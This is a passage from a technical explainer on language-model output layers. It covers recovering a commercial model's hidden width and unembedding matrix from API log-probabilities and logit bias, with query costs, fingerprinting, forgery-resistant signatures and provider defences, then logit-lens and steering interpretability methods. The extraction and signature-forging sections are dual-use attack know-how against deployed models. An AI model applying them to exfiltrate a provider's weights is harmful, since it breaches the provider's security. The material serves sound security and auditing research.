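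They had two reasons for estimating a width of 4,096 rather than accepting the higher reading. First, faulty outputs, whether from their own code or from OpenAI's, would add new directions and make the model look wider. If 504 outputs were corrupted, for example, a model of width 4,096 would appear to have a width of 4,600. Second, designers traditionally choose powers of two, and 4,096 is the nearest one below the reading.

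The first reason is sound, but it requires about 8 or 9% of the outputs to be faulty. Finlayson and colleagues suggest this is possible but don't identify the faulty outputs. The reading of 4,600 is also not a strict upper limit. GPT-2 Small appeared narrower than it was, so a model wider than 4,600 could produce this reading if it barely used some directions.

The second reason is weaker, because several OpenAI models have widths that are not powers of two, including GPT-2 XL (1,600), babbage-002 (1,536) and gpt-oss (2,880). Designers do tend to prefer multiples of a round number, but this doesn't single out 4,096 either, since 4,608 is nine times 512 and lies inside the measured range.

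OpenAI confirmed the other study's result, but this doesn't settle the width for the public because the number remains unpublished. The confirmation also concerns different versions of the model, and OpenAI could have changed the width between versions. The figure of 4,096 is a reasonable guess based on a measurement of roughly 4,600, so citing it as the measured width overstates the result.

### What the width says about the number of parameters

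Providers may object to disclosing d because it hints at the size of the whole model. In an ordinary transformer, each layer has roughly 12d² parameters, about 4d² for attention and 8d² for the feed-forward step. At a width of 4,096, this is about 200 million per layer, or about 6.4 billion across 32 layers. Most known transformers of this width have around 7 billion parameters, and Finlayson and colleagues infer that gpt-3.5-turbo probably uses about as many for each token.

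Estimating a model's size from its width also requires the number of layers, which the output layer doesn't reveal. Designers usually increase width and depth together, because models that are unusually narrow or wide for their size often perform worse. The width of an ordinary transformer therefore gives only a plausible range for its size.

For a mixture-of-experts model, even the range can be badly wrong, because extra experts add parameters without changing d. Finlayson and colleagues acknowledge that gpt-3.5-turbo could have many more than 7 billion parameters if it uses this design.

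The singular values can't be used to distinguish OpenAI's two gpt-oss models, because both have the same width. An ordinary transformer of width d has about 12d² parameters per layer, or about 100 million at this width. It would need more than 1,100 layers to match the total parameter count of gpt-oss-120b, but only about 50 to match the number of parameters that model uses per token.

The count also measures only the width of the vector that enters W, so for DeepSeek-V4 it would give d, not the 4d of the wider stream between its layers. If W were a product of two thinner matrices, as in Godey and Artzi's training experiments, the count would give the product's rank r, however wide the layers below were.

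A change in the hidden dimension d is easier to interpret than the value of d itself. If d changes while the API name stays the same, the provider has replaced the model, regardless of how many parameters it has. Finlayson and colleagues suggest that customers could monitor models this way.

### What APIs expose in 2026

OpenAI and Google changed their APIs after Carlini and colleagues warned them, so the 2024 costs of recovering the hidden dimension no longer apply. Some of the API features the method needs are still available, though not for every model.

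According to *Create chat completion*, OpenAI's reference page for its chat API, customers in 2026 can request the log-probabilities of up to 20 of the most likely tokens at each position, up from five in 2024. They can also still add a bias between −100 and 100 to the logits of tokens they choose. The page specifies that the bias takes effect before sampling, but not whether the returned log-probabilities include it. If they do, each query would reveal 19 new values instead of four, and finding the hidden dimension would take about a fifth as many queries. Otherwise, customers see the same 20 tokens whatever the bias, and have to use methods that observe only the sampled token.

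OpenAI warns that support for these options varies by model, especially among newer reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, users quote an error message that reasoning models don't support log-probabilities, although one user still received some from GPT-5.1. For GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, OpenAI allowed log-probabilities only with the reasoning effort set to "none".

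If the same rule applies to GPT-6, the most capable models return no log-probabilities. According to OpenAI's *model guidance*, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol can't run with reasoning effort "none", while GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna can. OpenAI is also retiring gpt-3.5-turbo, the model that both groups studied. It set 28 September 2026 as the shutdown date for gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 and 23 October for gpt-3.5-turbo-0125.

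Google increased access when it announced, in *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025), that its Gemini models would return log-probabilities for the chosen token and the main alternatives through Vertex AI, its cloud platform for developers. The Google Cloud API reference describes a setting for the number of alternatives, and the documentation for LangChain, a third-party programming library, gives its range as 1 to 20. A user on Google's developer forum reported in *Missing logprobs support in Next Gen "Interactions" API (GenerationConfig_2)* that a newer interface omits these settings.

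Twenty log-probabilities per prompt are useful for judging a model's confidence in its answer, but counting singular values requires thousands of values per prompt. Without a bias option or an equivalent, a customer can't choose which tokens appear among the 20, and in 2024 Finlayson and colleagues knew of no way to rebuild full outputs from such an API.

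## Recovering the output matrix and identifying models

The outputs that reveal a model's width also reveal its unembedding matrix W, up to an unknown change of coordinates. Carlini and colleagues call this stealing a layer of the model. Finlayson and colleagues use the same information to identify which model produced an output.

### W in unknown coordinates

Each logit vector is W times a hidden state. If an outsider writes d independent logit vectors side by side as columns, the result is W times a d-by-d matrix of hidden states, so it is already W in different coordinates. Using more than d outputs reduces the effect of rounding. The singular value decomposition of the stacked outputs is

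HWᵀ = PΣRᵀ,

where Σ holds the d nonzero singular values, and the columns of P and R are perpendicular vectors of length 1. Transposing both sides and multiplying by P gives

RΣ = WHᵀP = WG.

The outsider can compute RΣ but knows neither W nor the d-by-d matrix G = HᵀP.

In the toy model, W has the rows (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) for "help", "food" and "fish". If G has the rows (1, 1) and (0, 1), then WG has the rows (1, 1), (0, 1) and (1, 2). The hidden state (1, 1) becomes G⁻¹h = (0, 1), and the logits are still 1, 1 and 2. The row for "fish" is still the sum of the other two, because a change of coordinates preserves all linear relations among the rows. An outsider can therefore find unargmaxable tokens without knowing G, as Finlayson and colleagues point out. But lengths and angles change, so the rows for "help" and "food", which are perpendicular in W, are 45 degrees apart in WG.

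Log-probabilities leave a further ambiguity, because adding the same vector v to every row of W adds v · h to every logit, which doesn't change the softmax output. An outsider can therefore recover only the differences between rows. Chen and Gong (2026) show in *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition* that when an API adds a customer's bias to the logits, rounding errors can reveal the missing part. They recovered the 512-by-64 output matrix of a small model, up to G, from its chosen tokens alone.

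### Accuracy and cost

To measure the error on models with public weights, Carlini and colleagues multiplied the recovered matrix by the d-by-d matrix that brought it closest to the true W, then computed the root-mean-square difference between the entries. The error was 0.0004 and 0.0006 for the two GPT-2 models and between 0.00003 and 0.00008 for the Pythia and LLaMA models, compared with 0.02 for a randomly initialized matrix.

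The alignment uses the true W, so it could make a poor recovery look good, but it has too few free parameters to have much effect. Even for LLaMA-65B, where d is about a quarter of V, aligning an unrelated random matrix to W would remove only about 14% of the error.

The researchers also recovered W for two of OpenAI's commercial models. They did not run the full procedure on the other three, to protect the weights, and estimated the cost instead:

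| Model | Error in W | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| ada | 0.0005 | $4 |
| babbage | 0.0007 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | not run | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | not run | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | not run | $8,000 (estimate) |

W is only a small part of a large model, about 0.5% of the parameters in gpt-oss-120b.

### Why logits alone can't determine W

More queries don't remove the ambiguity, because models with different output matrices can have identical outputs. In a transformer without normalization, each attention or feed-forward step reads from the residual stream through one matrix and writes to it through another. For any invertible matrix S, multiplying the token embeddings and all the writing matrices by S, and the reading matrices by S⁻¹, changes the residual stream from x to Sx. Every step still reads S⁻¹Sx = x and computes what it did before. The final hidden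 state h becomes Sh, and replacing the output matrix W with WS⁻¹ gives the same logits, Wh.

Normalization rules out most choices of S because it rescales each vector according to its length, and a general S changes some lengths more than others. Rotations and reflections preserve length, so normalization doesn't rule them out. Carlini and colleagues prove that in all common transformer designs, logits can determine W only up to such a transformation.

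Information from outside the logits might narrow down the output matrix W further. Providers often store weights in 4 or 8 bits, which allows only a limited set of values. Carlini and colleagues suggest that only one of the infinitely many candidates for W would fit those values, but finding it is computationally hard in general.

### From a sphere to an ellipsoid

Normalization also makes it possible to reduce G to a rotation or reflection. RMSNorm scales each vector so that its squared coordinates average 1, which puts all the vectors on a sphere of radius √d. The model then multiplies each coordinate by a learned number, a linear step that can be treated as part of W. A linear map turns a sphere into an ellipsoid, so the logits lie on an ellipsoid inside the output subspace.

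If the toy model ends in RMSNorm, its hidden states satisfy h₁² + h₂² = 2. In the outsider's coordinates, a = h₁ − h₂ and b = h₂, this circle becomes the ellipse

a² + 2ab + 2b² = 2.

The outsider can find the three coefficients by fitting an ellipse to the observed points. They are the entries of GᵀG, which has the rows (1, 1) and (1, 2). Any matrix M with MᵀM = GᵀG equals G multiplied by a rotation or reflection. Multiplying the recovered matrix WG by M⁻¹ therefore gives W up to a rotation or reflection, so the rows for "help" and "food" are perpendicular again.

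For a model with d = 4,096, this reduces the number of unknowns from 16.8 million to 8.4 million and gives the outsider the lengths of the rows and the angles between them. Many uses don't require this much information. For example, *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025) proves that log-probabilities determine the final hidden state up to a linear map, and uses the transformed state as a compact input for reconstructing prompts.

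Fitting the ellipsoid is much harder than finding WG. The ellipsoid has about d²/2 coefficients, so fitting it requires about d²/2 outputs and time proportional to d⁶. Carlini and colleagues did this for Pythia-14M but considered it impractical for large commercial models.

### What the geometry adds

*The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (Khilar, 2026) describes the possible outputs by a set of linear equations, which define the subspace, and one quadratic equation, which defines the ellipsoid. The paper presents this as a clearer account of the existing method rather than a new method, and tests it only on toy models.

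Khilar added random noise to the logits of a model of width 64, where the logits were of roughly unit size. As the standard deviation of the noise rose from 0.0001 to 1, the error in the recovered W rose from 0.000003 to 0.036. The estimated width was still 64 every time, although the ratio that marks the drop in the singular values fell from about 25,000 to 2.6. It may therefore be possible to recover the width even when noise spoils the estimate of W. A real model might be easier to protect, since some models, such as GPT-2 Small, have directions that they barely use, and noise would hide those first.

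Khilar also examined what the outputs reveal about the layer below W. In one toy model, a nonlinear layer produced the hidden states from 8-dimensional inputs. The hidden states spanned 40 dimensions, so counting singular values would give 40, but they lay on a curved surface whose dimension, measured locally, was 7 or 8.

Of the 2,048 weights in that layer's first matrix, 1,792 could vary without affecting any output. Khilar argues that this freedom explains why nobody has extended the method to deeper layers. But the 87.5% share follows from the design, in which inputs use only 8 of 64 dimensions. Weights that don't affect any output also don't matter to someone who only wants to copy what the layer does. In a blog post, Carlini and colleagues explain more convincingly that the method depends on linearity, so even one nonlinear step breaks it.

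### The output subspace as a fingerprint

Outsiders can identify a model by its output subspace even without knowing W. In the toy model with the fourth token "and", whose row is a weighted average of the other three, every context satisfies

log p_and = 0.3 log p_help + 0.3 log p_food + 0.4 log p_fish.

If training moved the row for "and" from (0.7, 0.7) to (0.7, 0.8), most outputs would no longer satisfy this equation. A real model has V − 1 − d independent equations of this kind, which is nearly 50,000 for Pythia-70M.

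In 2024, Finlayson and colleagues tested whether an output can identify the model version that produced it, using one output from the version of Pythia-70M saved at training step 120,000. They tried to write it as a weighted sum of other outputs from the same version, from other versions of the model, and from other Pythia models. Only outputs from the same version gave a close fit, and even the versions saved just before and after it did not. The test doesn't require the prompt, but it needs log-probabilities for at least d + 2 tokens, since a subspace of dimension d can match any smaller set of values.

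Comparing outputs and subspaces over time can also show what kind of update a provider has made. Finlayson and colleagues interpret the possible results as follows:

| Logits for the same prompt | Output subspace | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Unchanged | No update |
| Changed | Unchanged | A new hidden prompt, or further training that left W alone |
| Changed | Changed by a low-rank update | LoRA, a cheap form of training that adds a low-rank matrix to the weights |
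| Changed | Changed more broadly | Further training of the whole model |

"Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information" leaves an efficient test for LoRA updates to future work. A LoRA update that doesn't change the output matrix W also leaves its column space unchanged, so it would look like a new hidden prompt.

The fingerprint could also reveal that a company is selling access to an open model in breach of its licence, even if the company hides the model behind its own prompt. Two independently trained models are very unlikely to share a subspace, so a match is strong evidence of a common output layer. But a mismatch proves little, because a company can change the subspace with a small amount of further training.

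Anyone who has collected enough outputs from a model to learn its subspace can also forge a match by adjusting another model's log-probabilities to fit. In the toy example, this only requires setting p_and to satisfy the equation and renormalizing.

### A signature that is harder to forge

*Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2025) proposes the ellipsoid as a better test. To check an output, the verifier maps it back through the output layer to the normalized vector and measures that vector's length. If the model produced the output, the length is correct. The verifier needs only one full set of log-probabilities and the parameters of the final layers. Almost all current models end with normalization, so they have this signature without their developers having to add it.

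The researchers tested this with OLMo 2 7B, Llama 3.1, Qwen 3 8B and gpt-oss. They first adjusted each model's outputs to fit the other models' subspaces, so that the subspace alone could not distinguish them. The model that produced an output still matched it best, by several orders of magnitude. The test even separated the final OLMo 2 model from the version saved just before it.

Forging this signature by the obvious route means finding the ellipsoid. Finlayson and colleagues estimated the cost of collecting enough outputs at OpenAI's prices in September 2025:

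| Model | Width | Outputs needed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | 1.2 million | $1,056 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | 4,650 (assumed) | 10.8 million | $150,699 |
| Llama-3-70B, at GPT-4 Turbo's price | 8,192 | 33.6 million | $16.5 million |

The cost grows slightly faster than d³, because the forger needs about d²/2 outputs and about d log-probabilities for each. If gpt-3.5-turbo has a width of 4,096, the cost for that model falls to roughly $100,000.

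Computation is a bigger obstacle than the price of the queries. Fitting time grows as d⁶, so doubling the width multiplies it by 64. Finlayson and colleagues accurately recovered the ellipsoid of a model with a width of 64 and timed the fitting for up to 256 dimensions on 64 processors. They extrapolated that fitting a typical model with 70 billion parameters would take thousands of years, though they warn against taking the figure literally. A width of 8,192 is 32 times the largest they timed, so the fitting would take about a billion times as long.

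This is much weaker than cryptographic security, where the work typically grows exponentially with key length. Finlayson and colleagues also can't rule out a method that forges outputs without fitting the ellipsoid. A forger who can submit unlimited guesses might manage this, because the ellipsoid adds only one equation to those of the subspace. The forger could move a vector along a line that crosses the surface, in steps as small as the verifier's tolerance, until it passes. A verifier would therefore have to limit the number of attempts.

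Finlayson and colleagues suggest that providers could give their ellipsoids to a trusted third party. If a user sued over a harmful output and the provider denied producing it, the third party could check the output's log-probabilities against the ellipsoid. Someone could still assemble a false text from genuine outputs, each taken from a different conversation. A database of all the model's outputs would expose this but might be too expensive to keep. The third party could instead reconstruct the preceding text from each output and check whether it matches the text presented. The third party could also forge outputs, since the ellipsoid works like a shared secret key.

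### Defences and what they cost

All the extraction methods in the two 2024 papers depend on the logit bias, so removing it stops them. Carlini and colleagues note that Anthropic's API was never vulnerable because it didn't offer a logit bias. But customers use the bias to control a model's output, for example to keep it in a required format. A list of banned tokens would preserve part of that function without exposing the logits.

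Removing log-probabilities while keeping the bias offers less protection, since customers can still search for the logits one token at a time, as *Language Model Inversion* (2023) proposed. Finlayson and colleagues estimated that for a model like gpt-3.5-turbo, this simple search would raise the cost of finding the output subspace from $512 to $16,384. But customers could share the subspace, so only one would have to pay for it.

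A provider can also keep both features but forbid customers to use them in the same query, as OpenAI and Google chose to do. Carlini and colleagues say they thought of the method in 2020, realized in October 2023 that it would work on commercial APIs, and warned the providers that December. Google changed its API after the standard 90-day waiting period, and OpenAI followed on 3 March 2024. Extraction is still possible under this restriction, but the researchers estimate that it is about ten times as expensive.

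A provider could limit the number of biased queries for each prompt, which would stop a customer from collecting d values for that prompt. But the provider would have to track queries across accounts, which raises privacy problems, and a limit based on d would reveal d.

Adding noise to the logits makes the model harder to copy but also less useful, and Khilar's results suggest that as noise increases, the recovered W becomes inaccurate long before the width is hidden. The rounding from storing weights in fewer bits does not hide the width. Carlini and colleagues found the same width for LLaMA-7B with the same number of queries at 16, 8 and 4 bits.

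A provider can make the model look wider than it is. Carlini and colleagues added 256 columns to GPT-2 Small's output matrix W and fed them random numbers, scaled so that they barely affected predictions. The model appeared to have a width of 1,024 instead of 768. This defense makes W a third larger, and if the random numbers change with every query, an attacker could gradually remove their effect by averaging the answers to a repeated query.

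The most thorough defence is to remove the rank limit. Carlini and colleagues suggest widening the hidden state to more than V coordinates, with a nonlinear step before the last matrix, but that matrix would be impractically large. A smaller widening would still hide d, but an outsider could find the width of the new layer. Finlayson and colleagues point to designs such as byte-level models, but adopting one would require training a new model.

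These defences may not stop every attack. *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (2026) reports that major providers have since removed or restricted the logit bias, and claims to recover width, depth and parameter count with less access than any earlier method for finding the width. In *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues infer the numerical precision of a model's logits from 20 log-probabilities returned by a single query. They look for a constant that turns the log-probabilities back into numbers that a given format can store exactly. They found that GPT-4 used 32-bit logits, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 used a 16-bit format.

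### Theft or auditing

Carlini and colleagues treat extraction as a security problem, although they see no immediate practical consequences of learning W. They are concerned because nobody had previously extracted precise information about the weights of a deployed transformer, and later attacks might recover more. They recommend that providers consider security when designing APIs.

Finlayson and colleagues think the benefits outweigh the harms and see no need for providers to change their APIs. They argue that knowing a model's width doesn't help a competitor build a better one, and that customers gain a way to check whether a provider has quietly replaced the model they pay for.

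The evidence so far suggests that recovering W does little harm, since neither paper shows an attacker gaining much from W itself. The benefit depends on access that providers have since restricted, and adding false dimensions to the output would mislead auditors as much as thieves. A provider could give the final layers to a third-party auditor instead of publishing them, but the auditor would still need full sets of log-probabilities from the provider.

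## Which readings of the final hidden state are linear

Researchers who have a model's weights can use W directly to interpret hidden states, while outsiders have to reconstruct it first. Most of these researchers' methods treat the output layer as linear. That is exactly correct for some quantities, correct up to a scale factor that varies for others, and wrong for probabilities.

### Logits, log-odds and probabilities

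The table covers a model without an output bias, which would only add a constant for each token. w̄ is the mean of the V rows of W.

| Quantity | Formula | Linear in h? |
|---|---|---|
| Logit | wᵢ · h | Yes |
| Log-odds of two tokens | (wᵢ − wⱼ) · h | Yes |
| Centred log-probability | (wᵢ − w̄) · h | Yes |
| Log-probability | wᵢ · h − log Σⱼ exp(wⱼ · h) | No |
| Probability | exp(wᵢ · h) / Σⱼ exp(wⱼ · h) | No |

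The normalizing term in the log-probability depends on every token's logit, so a token's probability can fall even when its logit rises. In the toy model, moving h from (1, 1) to (2, 3) raises the logit of "help" from 1 to 2. But the logits of "food" and "fish" rise to 3 and 5, so the probability of "help" falls from 0.212 to 0.042.

For a small change δ in h, the log-probability of token i changes by about (wᵢ − μ) · δ, where μ is the average of the rows of W, weighted by the model's current probabilities. Since μ differs between contexts, the same δ can make a token more likely in one context and less likely in another. The probability itself changes by about pᵢ times that amount, so the change is tiny for a very unlikely token.

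Log-odds also stop being linear when they compare groups of tokens. An evaluator might add the probabilities of "yes" and "Yes" and compare the total with that of "no" and "No". *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), which uses open models to explain closed ones, points out that with one token per answer, the score is an exact dot product, apart from rounding. With several tokens per answer, it becomes an approximation in which softmax weights each token's row. The approximation is good as long as the same spelling dominates each group.

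### The scale set by the final normalization

The hidden state h is itself a nonlinear function of the residual stream. Let x be the stream after the last layer, before normalization. If s(x) is the root-mean-square size that RMSNorm divides by and g is its learned gain for each coordinate, the logits are

zᵢ = (wᵢ ⊙ g) · x / s(x),

where ⊙ means multiplying coordinate by coordinate. Apart from s(x), this is linear in x. The same holds for LayerNorm, apart from its fixed bias.

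The scale is the same for every token, so it acts like a temperature. A linear reading of x gives the correct ranking of the tokens and the correct ratios between their log-odds, but not the size of the log-odds.

Suppose the toy model ends in RMSNorm with a gain of 1. For x = (1, 1), the scale is 1 and the logits are 1, 1 and 2. If an attention head in the last layer adds (0, 2), x becomes (1, 3), the scale rises to 2.236, and the logits become 0.447, 1.342 and 1.789. The logit of "help" falls by more than half even though the head added nothing in the direction of "help".

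### Splitting a logit into contributions

Direct logit attribution uses the fact that x is a sum of the token's embedding and everything the layers have added to it. If c₁, c₂, … are these components, the logit splits into

zᵢ = (wᵢ ⊙ g) · c₁ / s(x) + (wᵢ ⊙ g) · c₂ / s(x) + …

Each term in the sum is one component's direct contribution to the logit. The sum is exact if every term uses the scale measured in that context. A head's output is a weighted sum over positions in the text, so researchers can also split its contribution by position. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) does this to compare how much two parts of a prompt add to a token's logit.

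An exact sum doesn't mean that each term gives the effect of removing that component. In the toy example:

| | help | food | fish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution of the earlier layers, (1, 1) | 0.447 | 0.447 | 0.894 |
| Contribution of the last head, (0, 2) | 0 | 0.894 | 0.894 |
| Total logit | 0.447 | 1.342 | 1.789 |
| Logit without the head | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The head contributes 0.894 to the logit of "fish", half the total. But removing the head raises that logit to 2, because the scale shrinks, and the probability of "fish" rises from 0.526 to 0.576.

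Contributions to a single logit can also mislead because the softmax depends only on differences between logits. The head adds 0.894 to the logit for "fish", but it adds the same amount to "food", so it doesn't favour either word over the other and its effect on "fish" is less specific than it looks. Attributing log-odds or centred logits avoids this problem.

Published formulas differ in how they include the normalization. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* leaves it out, which changes the size of all contributions, and also their proportions if the gain isn't folded into W. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) applies LayerNorm to each component separately. Taken literally, that formula gives contributions that don't add up to the logit. In the toy example with RMSNorm, the contributions for "fish" would be 2 and 1.414, while the true logit is 1.789.

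*Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) lists three sources of error in using the method to measure a head's causal effect. The first is the final normalization, which hardly affects comparisons between heads at one step but distorts comparisons between steps. The second is that later attention heads can amplify or cancel the head's output. The third is that later feed-forward layers can transform that output nonlinearly, so a head may have a large effect that applying W directly to its output doesn't reveal. The paper argues that a learned linear map could in principle correct the first two errors. For the second, this holds only if the later heads' attention patterns stay fixed, but those patterns also depend on the residual stream.

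Direct logit attribution is therefore most convincing alongside an experiment that changes the component. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) used it on a model that fills in Sudoku-like grids, and found heads that, when a column already contains a digit, lower that digit's logit in every cell of the column. The researchers then replaced the outputs of such heads with their averages and measured how the logits of illegal moves changed.

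### Reading intermediate layers with W

The logit lens applies the final normalization and W to the residual stream after an earlier layer. This gives the distribution the model would output if the remaining layers added nothing. At the last layer, it gives the model's actual prediction.

The normalization removes the intermediate vector's size. In the toy model, the vectors (0.1, 0.1) and (1, 1) both give "fish" a probability of 0.576 and make it 2.7 times as likely as "food". If a later layer adds (0, 2) to each, "fish" ends up 1.07 times as likely as "food" for the first vector and 1.56 times for the second. The lens therefore can't distinguish a prediction that later layers will easily change from one they will partly preserve. The formula in *LLM Microscope* (2025) omits the normalization. This preserves the vector's size but also drops the learned gain, which can change the ranking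 of tokens.

A bigger problem is that W was trained only on the last layer's output, and earlier layers may store the same information in other directions. In an example from *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023), the logit lens produced no interpretable output for GPT-Neo-2.7B before layer 21.

The tuned lens, which that paper introduced, first applies a learned affine map (a matrix multiplication plus a constant vector) to the intermediate vector. Each layer has its own map, trained to minimize the KL divergence between the model's final distribution and the lens's. This divergence is the extra cross-entropy from using the lens's distribution to predict tokens drawn from the model's.

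Recent results differ on how much a tuned lens improves on the logit lens. In *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026), middle-layer decoding accuracy was about 0.05 to 0.08 with the logit lens and 0.30 to 0.36 with a tuned lens, while the last layers were readable with either. The tuned lens also detected one computation six layers earlier than the logit lens did. *Surrogate Fidelity*, however, found little difference between the two lenses on 100 yes-or-no questions, in a test it describes as exploratory. The results are compatible because a lens needs to get only one direction right to compare two answer tokens.

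Most logit lens errors seem to be failures to detect information in the hidden state, rather than false detections. Patchscopes is a method that inserts a hidden state into another prompt and lets the model decode it. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) compared it with the logit lens on 8,864 reasoning steps from three models. At middle layers, the two methods agreed in 75.6% of steps on whether the state already pointed to the correct answer. In nearly all the other steps, only Patchscopes detected the answer. The paper also reports at least 99.2% agreement between the logit lens and a tuned lens, but the tuned lens was trained on just 30 examples, far too few to fit a full affine map well.

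Training a lens to match the final output can hide intermediate results. If later layers usually turn an intermediate result into a particular answer, the affine map can learn the same step and show the answer instead. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability methods, cites evidence that the tuned lens skips intermediate steps more than the logit lens does.

The training objective may also explain what the tuned lens shows in early layers. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) found that the tuned lens's top predictions in these layers are mostly very common tokens, while the logit lens's are mostly tokens outside the 1,000 most common. When the input to the tuned lens contains no information it can use, it can minimize the KL divergence by returning the average of the model's predictions, which ranks common tokens highest. The pattern is therefore weak evidence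 that the model itself starts by predicting common tokens, and the paper tests whether the training of the lens is responsible.

The Jacobian lens is meant to avoid this by not training on the model's predictions. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* defines the lens using one matrix per layer. The matrix describes how a small change in that layer's residual stream would change the final residual stream at the same or a later position, averaged over 1,000 prompts. The lens multiplies an intermediate vector by this matrix, normalizes the result and applies W. This replaces the remaining layers with a linear approximation of their average effect, which may be inaccurate in any particular context. The lens's readings are still noisy in roughly the first third of the model.

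These lenses do not show whether the model uses the information they decode. *PatchLens* (2026) notes that later layers may overwrite a token that ranks first at layer 10, and that information those layers do use may never appear among the top tokens. All the lenses also end in the same W and softmax, so their distributions lie in the model's output subspace. They cannot display a mixture of two predictions that lies outside that subspace.

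### Averaging two hidden states

It is tempting to think that the average of two hidden states predicts the average of their distributions. But what the average state averages is the logits, and the exponential turns this into multiplication. If two states give token i the probabilities pᵢ and qᵢ, their average gives it a probability proportional to

√(pᵢqᵢ).

In the toy model, the states (3.664, −0.431) and (−0.431, 3.664) produce the first two rows of this table:

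| | help | food | fish |
|---|---|---|---|
| First state | 0.60 | 0.01 | 0.39 |
| Second state | 0.01 | 0.60 | 0.39 |
| Average of the two states | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.72 |
| Mixture of the two distributions | 0.305 | 0.305 | 0.39 |

Neither state gives "fish" the highest probability, but their average does, by a wide margin, because "fish" is the only token that is fairly likely under both. Matching the mixture of the two distributions would require the state (0.246, 0.246), while the average state is (1.616, 1.616).

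Normalization can make the effect stronger. The two original states have the same length, but their average is shorter. If a model averaged them before the final normalization, and the normalization restored the original length, "fish" would get a probability of 0.87 and the other two 0.06 each.

Park, Nief and colleagues (2026), in *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, compare averaging hidden states to a logical AND and mixing output distributions to an OR. In one example, the first context leads to "Paris" and the second to "Berlin". Halfway between the two hidden states, both names lose probability to words that fit both contexts, such as "the" and "called".

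They also describe a second way to move between two hidden states, which is to average their values of μ, the probability-weighted average row, instead of the states themselves. They say this gives a mixture of the two distributions. This is exactly true in the toy model, which can produce any distribution with no zeros over its three tokens. When V is much larger than d, the mixture usually lies outside the output subspace. The state with the same average row as the mixture then gives the closest distribution that W allows, by Ganea and colleagues' result on cross-entropy. In the farm example, this distribution is no better than the one from averaging the hidden states, since both give each of the four words a probability of 0.25.

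The same arithmetic applies when researchers average the hidden state over many contexts, as they often do. Applying W and the softmax to this mean gives the normalized geometric mean of the contexts' next-token distributions, which favours tokens that are plausible in every context over those that are very likely in only a few.

### Holding two candidate answers

A model with two good candidates for the next token has to give both a high logit without doing the same for a third. Adding the two candidates' directions works well if no other row overlaps with both. Suppose that 10,000 tokens have perpendicular rows of equal length, which is roughly true of random rows in hundreds of dimensions. One hidden state gives "cat" a probability of 0.8, another gives "dogs" 0.8, and each spreads the rest evenly. The true mixture gives each word 0.40. The possible combinations of the two states give:

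| Combined state | Probability of each candidate |
|---|---|
| Average | 0.02 |
| Sum | 0.44 |
| Either one, rescaled to the length of one original state | 0.13 |

Averaging the hidden states for two answers halves both answers' logits, so most of the probability goes to the thousands of other tokens. Adding the states keeps both logits at full strength, but the sum is 1.41 times as long as either original, and a final normalization may prevent that. A model can still represent both candidates with confidence if its states for single answers have some of their length in directions that hardly affect the logits. A state for two answers can then use that length to raise both logits.

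### Steering shifts log-odds, and other tokens too

Steering means adding a vector v to a model's hidden state to change its behaviour. At the final hidden state, this multiplies the probability of each token i by exp(wᵢ · v) and renormalizes. The log-odds of tokens i and j therefore shift by (wᵢ − wⱼ) · v, the same amount in every context. If only two tokens have non-negligible probability, the probability of one follows an S-shaped curve as the steering strength increases.

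Steering usually takes place in earlier layers, where nothing guarantees such a simple pattern. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) found an S-shaped curve when steering models towards particular personas, but only over a limited range of strengths. The final normalization alone would limit this range, because for very large v the normalized state depends only on the direction of v, so the log-odds level off.

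Constant shifts in log-odds can still have unwanted effects on probabilities. Suppose a user wants to steer the toy model from "help" to "food", starting from the first state in the averaging example. The natural steering vector is the row for "food" minus the row for "help", which is (−1, 1). It leaves the logit of "fish" unchanged. Adding 4.09 times this vector gives the second state, as desired. But halfway there, the hidden state is the average of the two states, and the probability of "fish" has risen from 0.39 to 0.72.

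Park and colleagues (2026) found this leak in Gemma-3-4B, an open model from Google. They gave the model an unfinished sentence about what taxpayers pay "to build and", and steered it from plain verbs such as "maintain" towards forms such as "maintains". Along the way, much of the probability went to unrelated tokens such as "to".

Their alternative, dual steering, moves the average row μ, rather than h, in the chosen direction. In the toy example, moving μ along (−1, 1) keeps the probability of "fish" at exactly 0.39 and shifts probability from "help" to "food". A linear probe is a learned vector whose dot product with h measures a concept. They prove that among all states with a given probe value, dual steering finds the one whose distribution has the smallest KL divergence from the original.

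To take a small step, the method solves

C Δh = ε v

for the change Δh, where ε is the step size and C is the covariance matrix of the rows of W, weighted by the model's current probabilities. When a model is confident, C is nearly singular because only a few tokens have any weight, so the method adds a small constant to its diagonal.

Dual steering preserved unrelated probabilities better than ordinary steering in Gemma-3-4B and in MetaCLIP-2, a model that matches images to text. Ordinary steering also did fairly well when its vector was the mean difference between hidden states with and without the concept. The experiments cover only the layer that feeds the softmax, so they don't show how well dual steering would work in earlier layers.

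### Angles and lengths

Similarity between hidden states is usually measured by the cosine of the angle between them. The model's outputs don't determine this angle, because a change of coordinates can alter it without changing any logit.

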